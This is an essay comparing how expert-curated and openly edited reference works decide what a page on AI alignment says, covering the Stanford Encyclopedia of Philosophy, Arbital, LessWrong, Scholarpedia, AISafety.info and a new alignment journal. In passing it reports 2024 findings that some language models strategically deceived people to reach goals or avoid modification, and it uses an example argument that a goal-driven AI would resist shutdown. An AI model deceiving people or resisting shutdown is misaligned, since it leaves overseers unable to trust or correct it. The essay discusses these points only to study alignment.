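# Expert-Curated and Openly Edited Reference Works on AI Alignment: Who Should Decide What a Page Says

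## Who decides what a reference page says

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Researchers study why a system might come to pursue other goals and what its developers could do about it.

A newcomer can learn about AI alignment from papers and blog posts, or from a reference work such as an encyclopedia, a wiki or a question-and-answer site. Papers and posts mostly stay as their authors left them. The editors of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguish their project from a journal by noting that journals typically do not update their articles, try to cover a whole subject, or link the concepts in one article to those in another. A reference work has to do all three, and for readers who are not specialists.

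According to *Our plans for hosting an EA wiki on the Forum* (2021), which announced a wiki for the effective altruism movement, readers who wanted a simple definition of one of the movement's terms often had to find a particular blog post from 2012 or ask someone who knew. A wiki lets ten people each write a small part of a summary that none of them would take on alone.

Editorial authority over a reference page consists of five powers: to create the page, edit it, approve or refuse edits, settle disputes about it, and remove it. Different people usually hold different powers.

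### Six sites and their rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy began in September 1995 and had nearly 1,800 entries by the summer of 2023, each maintained by an expert or a small group of experts. Its subject is academic philosophy, so it matters to alignment mostly as a model for other reference works. Volunteers have written Wikipedia, the general encyclopedia, since January 2001. Arbital, an attempted successor to Wikipedia, hosted explanations of mathematics and AI alignment. Its makers gave it up in 2017, and the staff of LessWrong moved its public pages to their own site in February 2025. LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI that opened in 2009, has wikitags, pages that label posts on a topic and carry an editable description of it. The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, began turning its own tags into a wiki in early 2021. The video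 maker Rob Miles founded AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site that launched publicly in 2023.

Four of these sites have written rules that show who holds which power: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Editorial Information*, Arbital's guide to its user groups, Wikipedia's user access levels page and consensus policy as they stood in 2024, and LessWrong's *Tagging FAQ*. Arbital's guide does not cover removing pages, but Bruylant (2016) promised in *Arbital scope* that the team would leave unlisted drafts alone unless they were illegal, spam or against policy, which implies that the team could delete pages.

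| Power | Stanford Encyclopedia | Arbital (mathematics section) | Wikipedia | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a page | Authors whom the board invites, or whose proposal it accepts | Any registered user, but unlisted until a reviewer approves | Accounts at least 4 days old with 10 edits | Any user |
| Edit it | The entry's author | Trusted users directly; other users by suggestion, except on pages they created | Anyone, on most pages | Any user |
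| Approve or refuse an edit | Subject editors and outside referees | Reviewers | On most pages nobody in advance; any editor may undo it afterwards | Nobody in advance; staff may overrule it afterwards |
| Settle a dispute | The Principal Editor, usually after consulting the board | Arbiters, the highest rank of user | Editors, by consensus | Staff |
| Remove a page | The editors, by retiring it to the archives | The site's team | Administrators, often after a discussion among editors | Staff |

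A work is expert-curated if people chosen for their knowledge write or approve its text, and openly edited if anyone, or anyone with an account, can change it without prior approval. None of the four columns is purely one or the other.

Wikipedia, the usual example of openness, lets almost anyone edit almost any article, but few people can delete one. In 2024, about 2.38 million accounts, most of them inactive, were old enough and had made enough edits to create an article, while 861 administrators could delete one. Those administrators have no more say over an article's content than any other editor, and according to Wikipedia's dispute resolution page, even arbitration, the site's last resort, does not cover disputes over content. On LessWrong, users can create a page the day they join, which Wikipedia does not allow, but the staff have the final say over which tags exist and what their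 descriptions contain. LessWrong is therefore more open than Wikipedia about who can start a page, but less open about who settles disputes over it.

Control is also shared in expert-curated works. An author at the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes the entry and keeps the copyright, but cannot publish it without a referee. Any reader may send criticism, and the author has to respond if the Principal Editor judges it valid.

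"Expert" also covers very different standards. The philosophers normally require a doctorate and refereed publications on the topic of the entry. Arbital asked its reviewers to know enough about the subject to recognise when they needed a second opinion, and its system of ranks applied only to mathematics. Elsewhere on the site, the owner of a page could choose which group of users had permission to edit it, according to Arbital's help page for editors. This is author ownership, which neither "expert" nor "open" describes, and it matters here because Arbital's alignment pages developed outside the mathematics section.

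### Why alignment is a hard case

In 2016 Arbital's team deliberately kept to mathematics. Bruylant said the site would hold off for the time being on other topics because almost all of them, even the history of mathematics, had more potential for controversy. People who disagree about an alignment page often have no equivalent of a mathematical proof to check, and several features of the field make their disagreements harder to settle than those in most academic subjects.

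Two widely discussed accounts of how advanced AI could go badly wrong, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), appeared as forum posts. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025), Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also wrote roughly a quarter of a million words on Arbital, mostly about alignment.

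An editor who works to academic standards has trouble with unrefereed forum posts. Under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Guidelines and Policies for Entry Content*, the bibliography is mainly for refereed work. An unrefereed post can go into a separate list of internet resources, for which the entry's author acts as referee. The balance of an entry should also match the balance of the literature, which is sensible when the debate took place there. If half of it took place on a forum, an author who weighs only the refereed half will get the proportions wrong. Wikipedia's sourcing rules raise a similar difficulty. But if such rules are dropped, the editor has to decide without referees' help which of thousands of posts deserve a mention.

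Alignment also has fewer specialists than an established branch of philosophy, where an editorial board can usually find one specialist to write an entry and another, with different views, to referee it. Many alignment specialists have publicly taken a side on the question that the page is about. Experts disagree even about whether the field's central worry is sound. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have warned that misaligned AI could endanger humanity. Sceptics, including Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, have variously argued that human-level AI is far off, that it would not seek power, or that aligning it will not be hard. An editor who invites any one of these four to write the page on AI risk has partly decided what the page will say. Opening the page to everyone probably doesn't solve this problem, because the people who care enough to edit it are likely to be partisans too.

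Writers on alignment also disagree about what "aligned" means. A system might be aligned with what its designers want, what its users want, widely shared values, the law, an objective morality, or what the designers would want if they knew more. A sentence such as "this method aligns the model" can therefore be true under one definition and false under another.

"Corrigibility" is a subtler case because the word can refer to two different properties. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* lists recommended Arbital pages, and one entry describes corrigibility as the property of an AI that lets its developers intervene once they find they have given it the wrong values. Another entry, on the "hard problem" of corrigibility, is about building an agent that reasons as its developers would from outside, regarding itself as incomplete and in need of correction. An AI might permit correction without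 reasoning that way, so two editors could argue for weeks about whether a system is corrigible while using the word differently.

Terms also go out of use. The same list includes Arbital's page on "context disaster", the possibility that good behaviour in training will not carry over to deployment, with a note that people would now call this "misgeneralization". Someone needs the authority to rename such a page, or at least to tell readers that the name has changed.

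Findings also date quickly. In 2024, researchers found that some advanced language models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3, sometimes strategically deceived people to reach a goal or avoid being modified. A page written in 2022 could have described such deception only as a prediction, and a page that still calls those two models the state of the art is now several generations out of date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expects its authors to update an entry every four or five years, and sooner if important research appears. That seems often enough for an entry on Kant, but an alignment entry on the same schedule would have gone from 2022 to 2026 or 2027 without a routine revision. Any earlier update would have depended on its author noticing what had changed and finding time to write it up.

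### Three tests

These difficulties suggest what to ask of any way of sharing out the five powers.

The first test is fair treatment of disputed claims. A reader should be able to tell that a claim is controversial, who disputes it and on what grounds, and the people who hold each view should recognise their own position in the description. Views do not all need equal space. Editors often disagree about how much space a view deserves, so the power to settle disputes matters a great deal on this test.

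The second test is accuracy over time. A page can be right when it is published and wrong two years later, even if nobody has edited it. So the test covers the original text, whether somebody later notices an error, and whether that person can correct it or must persuade someone who can.

The third test is participation, meaning whether people write pages and come back to maintain them. It is easy to overlook when comparing rulebooks, because a rulebook doesn't show how many people use it. A commenter under *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* called choosing which edits to accept the central problem of any wiki, after the problem of whether anyone cares about the wiki. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Forum, had already run into that earlier problem. *Our plans for hosting an EA wiki on the Forum* says that the Centre's previous attempt, a set of well-written articles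 called EA Concepts, lapsed mostly because creating and maintaining the articles took so much time.

Quartz's *This free online encyclopedia has achieved what Wikipedia can only dream of* described an "impossible trinity" of being authoritative, comprehensive and up to date, and credited the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with achieving all three. But philosophy departments supply that encyclopedia with a large pool of qualified authors, and its subject moves slowly enough for referees to keep up. In alignment, the same refereeing would still catch mistakes, but each correction would have to wait for review, and a researcher with one free afternoon might well write a forum post instead.

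Author ownership makes people more willing to write, because nobody else can rewrite their work, but it also lets an owner who is a party to a dispute describe the other side. A consensus page, a single text that all of a topic's editors must at least tolerate, gives the other side a way to object, but it can discourage the people who know most from contributing. The commenter on the Arbital import described reading Wikipedia articles on familiar subjects, thinking they could write a much better page, and expecting that whoever wrote the existing version would try to get the new one reverted.

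A wiki that succeeds in getting people to write becomes harder to keep accurate. When the EA Forum announced its wiki, one commenter recalled an employer's internal wiki that was immensely valuable but that staff were always promising to clean up. Its information went stale surprisingly quickly, and each new entry made the wiki more work to keep current.

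## The case for named experts and editorial boards

That internal wiki probably went stale because no one was responsible for any particular page. In an expert-curated work, one person is responsible for each page, and a second expert usually reviews the text before it is published.

Naming the author mainly helps the reader. Someone new to alignment cannot check most of the claims on a page about it, but can look up who made them. If Yann LeCun signed an article on AI risk, readers would know to look elsewhere for the worried view, just as they would look elsewhere for the sceptical view if Yoshua Bengio signed it. Either article would be just as one-sided without a signature, but readers would have no warning.

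A qualified referee also catches mistakes that a layman would miss. Suppose a page defines corrigibility as letting developers intervene, then cites a result about agents that regard themselves as incomplete. Every sentence might have a source, and a careful outsider would probably approve the page. Someone who works on the problem would see that the result concerns a different property from the one the page defined.

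Named experts also give readers someone to write to when a page is wrong. Scholarpedia, a peer-reviewed encyclopedia that opened in 2006, advertised this on its front page, promising that every article would have a person who looked after its content and whose reputation depended on it (reproduced in Open Access News, 2006). Someone whose name is on a bad page has a reason to fix it that an anonymous editor lacks.

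### From commission to archive

Each subject editor of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a philosopher on the editorial board who looks after one area, adds topics to the list of planned entries, and commissions people to write them. Writers usually need a doctorate and refereed publications, but according to the encyclopedia, a board member who knows a candidate's work can certify that person as qualified. An alignment encyclopedia would often need that exception, for example to commission Yudkowsky, who has no degree.

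The author then writes an entry, on average about 12,000 words long, under rules against arguing their own case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tells authors to identify controversial claims as controversial, to cite themselves sparingly, and not to showcase their own work. They may not use the entry to raise a new objection or answer an old one in a way that takes sides.

Before publication, the author must address the referees' constructive criticisms, and the editors can reject even an entry they invited. Referees also review substantive updates. The software shows them the old and new versions side by side with the differences highlighted, so they can check a revised paragraph without rereading the whole entry.

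The published entry carries its author's name, and under the encyclopedia's policy, its views are the author's own and not necessarily those of the editors or the university. The board therefore vouches that the entry is a competent survey without endorsing its conclusions.

After publication, a tracking system records the work due from each author and sends occasional reminders. Authors should add important new research without lengthening the entry, which can mean cutting a discussion that no longer matters much. When the Principal Editor upholds a criticism, the editors and the author negotiate a deadline that reflects the seriousness of the problem and the author's other commitments. If the author misses it, the editors can move the entry out of the active encyclopedia until a revision addresses the criticism. Removal is a real sanction, but the process is slow, and readers may still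 be using the uncorrected text in the meantime.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (SEP) saves a fixed edition of the whole encyclopedia automatically four times a year. *Importance of the SEP's Publishing Model* explains that it does this because a revision can change or delete a passage that somebody has already cited. Such archives would also let readers of an alignment encyclopedia compare what an expert wrote about deceptive AI in spring 2022 with what the same expert wrote two years later, and see which predictions had held up.

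All of this takes money, though not a large staff. Between 1998 and 2008, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy drew on grants totaling about $1.84 million, according to its published list.

### Curators in place of a board

Scholarpedia gives more of the work to people who already have articles there. In 2006, authors joined by invitation or public election. Under the later rules in Scholarpedia's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an editor can invite an author or any user can propose an article, but a proposal needs a sponsor who is already a curator, the expert responsible for a published article. Sponsors vouch that the topic falls within their expertise, that at least one author is an established expert, and that the topic suits an encyclopedia and does not duplicate an existing article.

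The article then goes to peer review, where two curators must accept it and any editor or invited reviewer can stop it. Scholarpedia publishes the names of those who approve an article but keeps rejections anonymous, so that a reviewer can turn down a powerful colleague's work without fear of reprisal. Authors have an incentive to invite reviewers whose names will add credibility.

Once the article is ready for publication, its authors choose the most established expert among them as its curator. Any user can then edit the article, but the edit stays hidden until the curator or at least two past contributors to the article approve it. Because contributors can approve a fix when the curator is busy, this avoids a bottleneck in the Stanford model, where a correction has to wait for the author.

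The contributors are still constrained, however. They gain credit when their verdict on an edit matches the final decision, incur a small penalty when they differ from the curator, and lose their vote if they are wrong more often than right. Scholarpedia calls this the "What Would Curator Do?" philosophy, and says it lets a curator's influence persist even if the curator is rarely active. That seems fine for an article on Bayesian statistics. On a disputed alignment question, it would reward people for predicting one expert's opinion, and contributors who kept trying to correct that expert's slant would be the most likely to lose their vote.

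### Hiring experts for alignment

Luke Muehlhauser's *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* (2012), an early attempt to bring expert curation to this field, proposed a site modeled on Scholarpedia, where only carefully selected authors could write and experts would curate the articles. Muehlhauser then ran the Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under the proposal, the institute's own researchers would be the first editors, and most of the authors would come from its staff, associates and part-time remote researchers.

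Muehlhauser wanted a wiki because nobody could easily get a clear picture of AI risk. A newcomer had to read several books and hundreds of articles and posts, fill in the missing steps, and spend dozens of hours talking to the leading experts. A wiki would also let readers skip what they already accepted. Someone who believed advanced AI was near, but thought it would be easy to confine, could go straight to the articles on confinement.

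The plan dropped the Scholarpedia model's formal peer review. Authors would instead revise articles continuously as experts commented on them. This was a bigger omission than it would be in most encyclopedias, because most of the articles would have contained research that had never appeared anywhere, even in a blog post. A referee at the Stanford Encyclopedia can compare an entry with the literature it surveys, but much of this wiki would have had no literature to check it against.

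Muehlhauser's rough budget covered two years and about 110 listed articles:

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Institute staff, 1,920 hours | $48,000 |
| Remote researchers and writers | $384,000 |
| Design, development and hosting | $30,000 |
| Total | $462,000 |

That is about $4,200 an article. The proposal gives the 1,920 hours as 80 hours a week for 24 months, which is probably a slip for 80 hours a month. If the weekly figure was right, the total would be more than 8,000 hours, and the true cost might have been higher.

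Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, thought the institute's resources would be better spent writing up its unpublished ideas as posts or papers, adding missing topics to the existing LessWrong wiki, or pushing for AI risk to become a proper academic discipline with researchers outside the institute and its allies. Dai had noticed that Muehlhauser tended to lay out the basics systematically in his writing and then trail off before reaching the new material, and did not want the institute to repeat this on a larger scale. Muehlhauser replied that work on all three had already begun.

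Dai's complaint seems to have been that a field should produce its research before it commissions an encyclopedia of it, which is not an objection to experts. The Stanford Encyclopedia's experience supports Dai, since its rules on balance and refereeing only work if there is already a published debate.

By November the institute had taken up one of Dai's suggestions. *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki* (2012) announced that the institute had created or greatly expanded a set of articles on the existing wiki, in preparation for the more ambitious one, and thanked 11 people for their work. The project's manager had put content before presentation and hoped that the LessWrong community would tidy up the grammar and style. One commenter asked whether anybody was checking that such edits didn't accidentally make the articles less accurate. Selected writers had produced the text, but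 no referee had to approve later changes to it.

AISafety.info later tried paying writers without requiring credentials. In early 2023 it offered up to five people $2,500 a month each for three months of full-time work summarising alignment research as answers to readers' questions. A charity called Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens funded the programme, which would cost at most $37,500. Applicants auditioned by joining Rob Miles's chat server, writing or improving answers, and giving other writers feedback, which the team measured partly by counting approving reactions. A second fellowship ran from July to October 2023, and the site soft-launched that October with 280 answers live and hundreds more in draft.

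Anyone who joined the editing team could suggest a change to any answer. Writers could ask for direct access to the answers they were working on, or earn the right to edit everything. When an answer was ready, its writer alerted the reviewers, who checked it on the site. Readers who could not find their question could ask the editors to answer it.

These fellows were experts mainly in explaining, which is reasonable to pay for, since a good researcher may write a page that no beginner can follow. But a fellow who had learned a debate from its papers might not notice when a summary gave one side's view of what the debate was about. At the soft launch, the team asked specialists to advise on answers in their own areas, which would help if the specialists had time.

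### A journal for a field that argues on forums

Specialists would have more to draw on when giving advice if alignment had a larger refereed literature. In early 2026 Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced a peer-reviewed journal for the field. The Alignment Journal team argued that reviewers have too little incentive to do careful work, that machine-learning conferences serve theoretical research badly, and that forums are fast but do not certify quality. The journal could give writers of reference works articles to cite that meet academic standards, though it is not a reference work, because its articles will stay fixed once published.

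The journal's eight senior editors decide which papers to accept, what is in scope and who joins or leaves their board. They decide policy by consensus until the journal adopts a formal governance system. They usually recruit another editor to run each paper's review. Seven advisers, including Paul Christiano, give strategic advice but do not normally make editorial decisions. An adviser can also agree to serve as ombudsman and hear complaints against the editors.

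The review design borrows from both journals and forums. Discussion between authors and reviewers stays private, but if the journal accepts a paper, it names the reviewers by default. One of them also writes a "reviewer abstract", a short guide to what the paper contributes, where it is weak and who should read it. The authors can ask for changes to the abstract and withdraw the paper if they don't get them. They cannot rewrite the abstract themselves, so readers get a critical opinion that the authors may not share.

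The Alignment Journal plans to pay reviewers, most likely $500 to $2,000 a paper. Under one proposed scale, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, double for an excellent report, with bonuses for finishing early and for writing the abstract. A reviewer who wrote an excellent report on a 20-page paper, finished two weeks early and wrote the abstract would earn $1,500. The founders tested a simpler version at a 2025 conference called ODYSSEY, which cost about $850 a paper. They had worried that authors and reviewers would quarrel over the abstracts, but there was very little conflict. The initial reports came in promptly, but reviewers were slower to reply after the conference, perhaps because the payment schedule rewarded only the report.

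When the Alignment Journal named its board, later in 2026, it was accepting papers by invitation only and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its scope is limited to theorems, formal frameworks, precise conceptual arguments and experiments that bear on them. It will reject benchmark papers, surveys without deep synthesis, and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and for now it is unlikely to review work on governance. Much of the work that an alignment encyclopedia has to summarise would therefore still have no referee.

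### One chair and thirty governments

The *International AI Safety Report* covers more of that ground and has far more political backing. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for the series. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a division of authority in which governments are closely involved with the text but do not write it.

A team of more than 30 writers, led by Bengio as Chair, had full discretion over the content. Outside specialists read early drafts. A combined draft then went to a panel of representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to senior advisers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The panel gave only technical feedback. The writers and the Chair adopted the suggestions they thought appropriate, and the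 Chair has ultimate responsibility for the result.

This arrangement lets the authors finish a long text even when reviewers disagree, because no country or company has a veto. The authors handle disagreement by setting out a range of possibilities, for instance that AI progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. The report also has a disclaimer at the front that it does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it.

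The published account of the process mentions no vote or dissenting opinions. A panel member who thinks one of those possibilities is absurd can tell the writers so, but readers will not learn who objected or why. The report therefore lacks part of what a signature is supposed to provide, because readers can see who is responsible for the text as a whole but not who believes any particular sentence in it.

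### Who picks the experts

Critics of expert curation say that whoever picks the experts picks the conclusions. One subject editor can have a lot of choice over what an encyclopedia covers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Past Contributing Subject Editors*, Nancy Tuana helped oversee the section on feminist philosophy for 13 years, and she and her co-editors drew up the list of entries, found authors and refereed the drafts. This may have worked very well, but if a subject editor thought some position not worth an entry, few readers would notice, because an encyclopedia does not show the entries that nobody commissioned.

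At Scholarpedia, existing curators sponsor new articles and vote to accept them, so current experts choose the next ones. Scholarpedia says its editors are, for the time being, responsible for preventing curators from colluding to publish bad articles.

The objection applies most clearly to the 2012 plan. Muehlhauser was "pretty sure" that the wiki would recommend considerable concern about AI risk, though he did not assume it would endorse the institute's specific positions. That conclusion may well have been right, but the institute existed because of that concern and was going to choose both the writers and the editors, so a reader who doubted the conclusion would have had good reason to doubt the process too. One commenter predicted that visitors would ask where the dissenters were, and suggested a companion question-and-answer site to attract them.

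Defenders of editorial boards can reply that every reference work has some way of selecting its writers. On an open wiki people select themselves, and nobody has to explain why they were the right people. When a board's members are named, critics can at least point out who is missing.

A reference work can also divide editorial authority. At the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the university's philosophy department has a say in who joins the board, while the Principal Editor judges complaints. Critics can appeal to the rule that an entry must reflect the balance of the literature. The *International AI Safety Report* goes further by letting governments with very different interests nominate its panel. The nominators include China but not the United States.

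These replies are strongest when the field is much bigger than the reference work. Thousands of philosophers have no ties to the Stanford Encyclopedia and could complain if its board were lopsided. Alignment has fewer such outsiders, and some of its institutions depend on a few donors. The Alignment Journal's founders say that their funders will influence how it develops.

Outside nominations help less than they seem to, because the Safety Report's panel advises but does not write. The Chair and the writers matter most, and Bengio, the Chair, has publicly expressed worry about AI's risks. But the team also included Sayash Kapoor as a writer and Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser, who have argued that AI is a "normal" technology that will change society gradually. Their presence makes it harder to call the report one camp's work, although readers cannot tell from a list of names how often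 their arguments changed the text.

### Referees with a stake

Even if the selection is fair, a small field may not have enough referees who are both qualified and disinterested. Philosophy has this problem in its smaller branches. Paul Vincent Spade organised the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's coverage of medieval philosophy, refereed 30 entries and wrote four. In alignment, Vanessa Kosoy, one of the journal's senior editors, co-invented infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework for agents whose models of the world cannot be fully correct. She is one of the people best qualified to judge a paper on it, but also one of the least disinterested.

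The journal's founders want reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, and the board already includes a theoretical neuroscientist and a statistician. Editors will typically invite at most one reviewer the author suggested. The founders also plan to announce submissions publicly so that qualified people can volunteer, although the volunteers may be people who already favour or oppose the paper. Naming reviewers after acceptance lets readers look for conflicts of interest, but the founders admit that a reviewer who unfairly gets a paper rejected can stay anonymous. They also admit that paying reviewers creates another conflict, because editors might favour reviewers they know.

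AI could ease part of the shortage of reviewers. The founders plan to use language models to find suitable reviewers, flag errors that a machine can check, and compare reviewers' comments with what the paper says. This would leave human referees more time for questions of judgement, but it would not provide neutral referees. A statistician from outside the field can check a proof but may be unable to tell whether a paragraph on power-seeking AI treats the sceptics fairly.

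For a reference page on a disputed question, two referees who disagree may be better than neutral ones, because each has a strong incentive to find the other side's mistakes. If they cannot agree on a passage, the editor could publish it with a short signed note from the dissenter, much as the journal prints a reviewer's caveats beside the authors' abstract. At the journal's planned rates, two referees would cost between $1,000 and $4,000 a page. The upper figure is nearly as much as Muehlhauser expected to spend on a whole article.

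## The case for letting authors own their pages

When an author owns a page, the author controls what it says. Critics who think it is wrong normally add a signed note of dissent or write a separate page, leaving the author's text unchanged.

Supporters can argue that shared editing suits facts better than arguments. Before Wikipedia, as Yudkowsky recalled in Arbital's *Solving online explanations*, people could have huge disputes over the population of Melbourne. An editor can correct a figure like that without disturbing the sentences around it, but the parts of an argument depend on one another. Suppose a page argues that an AI with almost any goal would resist shutdown, because it could not achieve the goal once it was off. A sceptical editor changes "would" to "might" in the second sentence. Another editor, thinking of today's chatbots, rewrites the definition of "goal" to include following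 instructions, including an instruction to shut down. Both edits are defensible, and a reviewer who checked them separately would probably approve both, but the conclusion no longer follows from the paragraphs above it.

One writer can also keep terms consistent across dozens of pages. According to an archived list of Arbital pages and their editors, Yudkowsky's pages included a glossary, a page on linguistic conventions, and a page defining "value" as a placeholder for the speaker's future goals for intelligent life. If twenty people had written those pages, several would probably have used "value" to mean something else.

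Authors who own their pages can also keep their own voice. According to *Choral Explanations and OER* (2016), an essay on open educational resources, people spend tens of thousands of hours editing Wikipedia's top articles, but mostly to remove voice, perspective and differing opinion. They spend far less time adding research or finding new ways to explain things. The essay criticizes the effect of this process on the prose, but still regards Wikipedia as one of the great achievements of networked culture. Arbital's page on corrigibility had the tagline "I can't let you do that, Dave", a joke about the computer that disobeys its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The tagline gives newcomers the idea in one line, but I doubt a committee would keep it.

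Even Arbital's makers, who wanted a collaborative site, took individuals' work as their model for good explanations. Andreev (2015), in *Arbital*, gave six examples of the memorable explanations the team hoped to host. At least five came from people known for working alone, including Scott Aaronson's essay on naming the bigger number and a Vi Hart video on spirals.

The last argument for author ownership is that without it, people may not write the page at all. An author may need a week to write a good explanation, and another editor can delete half of it in a minute. Gwern Branwen, whose personal website consists largely of long essays that Gwern keeps revising, gave this as one reason for no longer editing the English Wikipedia. In *Proposal*, a 2024 design for combining a forum with a wiki, Gwern described the sadness of watching other editors remove interesting quotations, funny captions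 and amusing details. Gwern also doubted that people who write on LessWrong for personal reasons would find it rewarding to work on an anonymous page written by consensus.

These arguments support author ownership more strongly for pages that explain a position than for pages that report a dispute. Yudkowsky also wanted Arbital to record every branch of an argument in one place, with some indication of who believed what, and a page written by one side's best advocate cannot do that alone.

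### Arbital's two sets of rules

Arbital gave authors some of this control. According to Arbital's help page for editors, a page's owner could choose which group could edit it and set an "edit karma lock", the minimum karma (a user's reputation score) needed to edit the page. An owner could therefore reserve a page for a few colleagues or shut out only newcomers.

The mathematics section worked differently. Arbital's guide to user groups divided people there into five ranks:

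| Rank | Powers in the mathematics section |
|---|---|
| Unregistered | Read pages |
| Registered | Create unlisted pages and submit them for listing; edit their own pages; suggest edits to others |
| Trusted user | Publish edits to any mathematics page without a lock; list new pages without approval |
| Reviewer | Approve or reject edits and new pages; promote trusted users; suggest new reviewers |
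| Arbiter | Choose reviewers; settle disputes; decide which pages enter the top two quality classes |

According to Arbital's guide for authors, users would gain trusted status after a few good edits, although a reviewer would still check their changes.

Under these rules, a page's creator could not normally stop trusted users from editing it. The exception for locked pages implies that even trusted users could not edit every mathematics page.

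In *Contributing to Arbital*, Bruylant (2016) asked writers not to think of themselves as owners of their pages. Arbital would always keep their original work in the edit history, and their opinions would be worth hearing, but "pages you create are not yours to control" and they should not expect the final say. Writers also released their text under a licence that let anyone reuse it with credit. Bruylant was addressing potential mathematics contributors, but the wording covered any page on the site.

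"Author ownership" therefore describes only part of how Arbital worked. The software let owners lock a page, but contributors were advised to expect other people to rewrite their pages. Permissions also depended on the page's domain, or subject section. Archived data for Andreev's introduction to the site shows that a visitor from outside its domain could propose an edit but not publish one. A user proposed two edits to that page in September 2019, but the live text in the archive still dates from August 2016. Arbital's makers had given up the project in 2017, so there was probably nobody left to approve the changes.

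### Who could edit the alignment pages

Arbital launched privately in December 2015, and its team expected more alignment content from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to Arbital's *Easier, better, faster, brighter* (2016). Value alignment was already an official domain on the site when the team announced soon afterwards that it was adding mathematics, according to Arbital's *Some men just want to watch the world learn*.

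Few outsiders could change anything in those early months. Yudkowsky explained in Arbital's appeal for investors that only selected invitees could comment or edit because the team had not yet built karma thresholds. The team planned to open the site to all groups by the end of March 2016, then moved the date to late April, and by June was asking the public to contribute mathematics. A later announcement, *Arbital's next pillar discussion*, still postponed open commenting and submissions because the team wanted to try out features and norms in a manageable environment, though anyone could create pages in the meantime.

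The credits also suggest a small group. The archived list names one editor for each Arbital page. It lists Yudkowsky for nearly all the alignment pages, including those on the orthogonality thesis (that an AI of any intelligence could have any goal) and the paperclip maximizer, and Nate Soares for corrigibility. It lists at least ten people for the mathematics pages. However, a page may have had contributors the list doesn't name, and LessWrong credits the alignment and mathematics writing of 2015 to 2017 to Yudkowsky, Soares, Paul Christiano and others.

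Yudkowsky also created a "work in progress" tag for pages that somebody was actively editing. Others were asked to check with that person before making major changes, but the tag did not lock the page.

The alignment pages were probably author-owned in practice, because one person wrote most of them and the team had let few others in. Arbital's help pages explain which locks an owner could use, but not which ones Yudkowsky or Soares used, so the alignment pages are weaker evidence for ownership than they first seem. Their single voice and consistent vocabulary might have been much the same on a site with no locks and one very productive contributor. The mathematics section does not settle the matter either, although the team said in *What's up with Arbital?* that it could not find enough people willing to write good explanations there.

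### What changed at LessWrong

When LessWrong's staff imported Arbital's public pages in February 2025, they invited people to edit them, especially stubs and other incomplete pages. But they said in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* that they would set a "substantially higher bar" for edits to high-quality Arbital pages, particularly those in a single author's voice.

For those pages, this comes close to reversing Bruylant's rule. A stranger who wants to rewrite Yudkowsky's explanation of the orthogonality thesis now has to overcome a presumption in favour of the existing text. The protection comes from the staff, though, not from a setting the author controls. The announcement does not specify how good an edit has to be, so would-be editors have to guess.

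The staff also decided which pages newcomers would see first. They picked about twenty they found most engaging and valuable, then ordered them by their own taste and feedback from paid test readers. LessWrong's introduction to the list says that neither Yudkowsky nor the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has endorsed the selection, though the staff planned to get Yudkowsky's approval before redirecting Arbital's old web addresses to the new pages. Authors can evidently lose control over which pages people read even when nobody changes their text.

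For people who disagree with a page, the more important change was to lenses, the alternative versions that appear as tabs beside the main text. Arbital had lenses too, but mostly for readers with different backgrounds. A page on probability might have one for mathematicians and another for people who knew only arithmetic. Arbital's guide also allowed a lens that was strictly better than the existing page. In its example, the main page about a television series is rambling and badly written, and has 150 likes. Someone writes a new version, which gets 200 likes in a week and soon becomes the main page.

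The guide ruled out using lenses to express disagreement. A reader who rejected a page's conclusion that humans cause global warming could use the voting feature or write a separate page, but was not supposed to make that page a lens. Dissenters could therefore always publish, but readers of the original page might never learn that the other page existed.

LessWrong's announcement introduced lenses as "opinionated tabs". In the comments, one reader took a lens to be a single person's view of a topic, while another insisted that lenses were for different audiences, such as specialists and ordinary people. I suspect the software encouraged the first reading. Arbital had recorded what readers needed to know before starting each page, which helped it send them to a version they could follow. LessWrong imported those prerequisites for the old pages, but people writing new wiki content could not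 use them.

Readers rank pages and lenses by liking them. A like is public, and it has the same weight as the user's strong vote, which on LessWrong grows with karma. The Concepts page, LessWrong's index to its wiki, orders pages by the best score that any version of each page has received:

| | Main text | Lens | Score used for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Page B | 40 | none | 40 |

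Page A comes first, even though its main text is less popular than Page B's. If LessWrong averaged the scores of each page's versions, the two pages would tie at 40.

Because the index ranks each page by its best score, a popular text's author need not fear that a weak lens will lower the page's rank. If somebody added a third version of Page A that scored only 5, the page would still count as 50, whereas its average would fall to about 28. But variety does not raise a page's rank, so a page with three different lenses that each score 45 would rank below a page with a single version at 50.

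Likes are also weak evidence of quality when few people have voted. Soon after the import, a commenter explained that much of the wiki's karma came from two voters, the commenter and Ben Pace. Another reader pointed out that the page for Rationality Quotes, a tag on 136 posts, had no karma and took many clicks to reach.

### A rival version in place of a fight

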